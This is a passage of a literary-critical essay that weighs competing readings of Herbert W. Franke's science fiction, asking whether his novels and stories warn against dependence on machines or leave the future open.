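Other links are weaker. Franke used the title *Zarathustra kehrt zurück* for both a radio play in 1969 and a story collection in 1977. The librarian in *Endzeit* and the murderous expedition leader in *Flucht zum Mars* are both named Ramses but have little else in common. The match between "Expedition" and *Zone Null* extends to the structure of the plot, but because both appeared in the same year, it doesn't show which one Franke thought of first.

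Esselborn argues that the collections treat the same themes as the novels and are their equals. If so, it is wrong to call even an earlier story a "rehearsal" for a novel, because the word implies that Franke was working towards the novel.

The novels have room to change their assumptions halfway through. A super-short story about Omnivac could show a revolt failing and end there. *Der Elfenbeinturm* takes the computer away, gives the rebels a planet of their own, and has them fail again, which rules out the easy explanation that the computer was to blame. *Das Gedankennetz* needs its length because readers have to believe in the sewers for a while before they can be fooled by them, and have to be fooled more than once before they start to distrust the next chapter. By contrast, the discovery that the explorers in *Der Orchideenkäfig* are remote-controlled is a single surprise of the kind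 that "Expedition" manages in six pages.

### A warning, or an open question?

Campoamor Stursberg reads Franke as a subtle and often pessimistic moralist who warns people against handing over their identity to machines that seem to make life easier. As an expert in cybernetics, Franke knew that every advance has a point of no return, after which people depend on it completely.

*Der Elfenbeinturm* supports this warning almost perfectly. So does *Der Orchideenkäfig*, and Esselborn also says that Franke considered total care by machines a dead end. *Ypsilon Minus* is harder to fit in. Erman's society has automated nearly everything and the state has altered his mind, yet he recovers enough of his old skill to threaten the system. If there is a point of no return, he seems to have recovered after passing it. The warning also loses some of its force when the alternative is human dictators, as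 in *Der Elfenbeinturm*, or a government that imprisons its own explorer, as in *Zone Null*.

Esselborn sees technology in Franke's work as ambivalent and adds that Franke doesn't build closed, unchangeable worlds. According to Esselborn, the situation seems hopeless in the novels of the 1960s and people can only flee, while in those of the 1970s and 1980s loners or groups resist and have some chance of success.

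The chronology fits poorly with both an early novel and a late one. In *Die Glasfalle* (1962), Abersen gives up, but his resistance has raised doubts, and the book closes with documents reporting that the colony has found new ways to develop. In *Sirius Transit* (1979), Barry Griffin ends up worse off than the rebels of 1965. *Die Stahlwüste* (1962) does fit, since its hero can be free only among exiles on the Moon.

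Esselborn's broader claim holds up better, though its two parts need separate support. Franke's societies can often change, as *Die Glasfalle* and *Ypsilon Minus* show, but people much more rarely use the technology itself to change them. Erman is the clear example, because he uses his knowledge as a programmer against the computer that employs him. In *Die Glasfalle* the change begins with one man's doubts, and no machine helps him.

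The later stories may support Esselborn's reading more strongly. The publisher's text for *Der Atem der Sonne*, the collection that contains "Computerland", says on Schweitzer Online that the stories are about the monstrous possibilities of the computer, which also open up new freedoms. It quotes a review in *Die Zeit* that says nearly all the stories rest on pairs of opposites, such as programming and passion, and offer no solutions. The description of *Paradies 3000* on the same site also pairs surprising opportunities with unusual dangers. Publishers write such texts to sell books, and a balance of hope and menace sells well, so these descriptions are weaker evidence than the plots would be.

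Franke's own remarks don't fully support either critic. According to art meets science, he never saw himself as a prophet, because he thought that genuine chance made the future unpredictable. That view is hard to reconcile with a fixed point of no return. It is compatible with Esselborn's openness, and Franke hoped that his readers would shape the future themselves. But he was not especially hopeful about the result. Art meets science lists two interviews from the spring of 2022, a few months before his death. One, which covered virtual worlds and the surveillance state among other topics, was headlined "The world will be different, but not better". The other was titled "I never intended to change the world. I wanted to point to problems."
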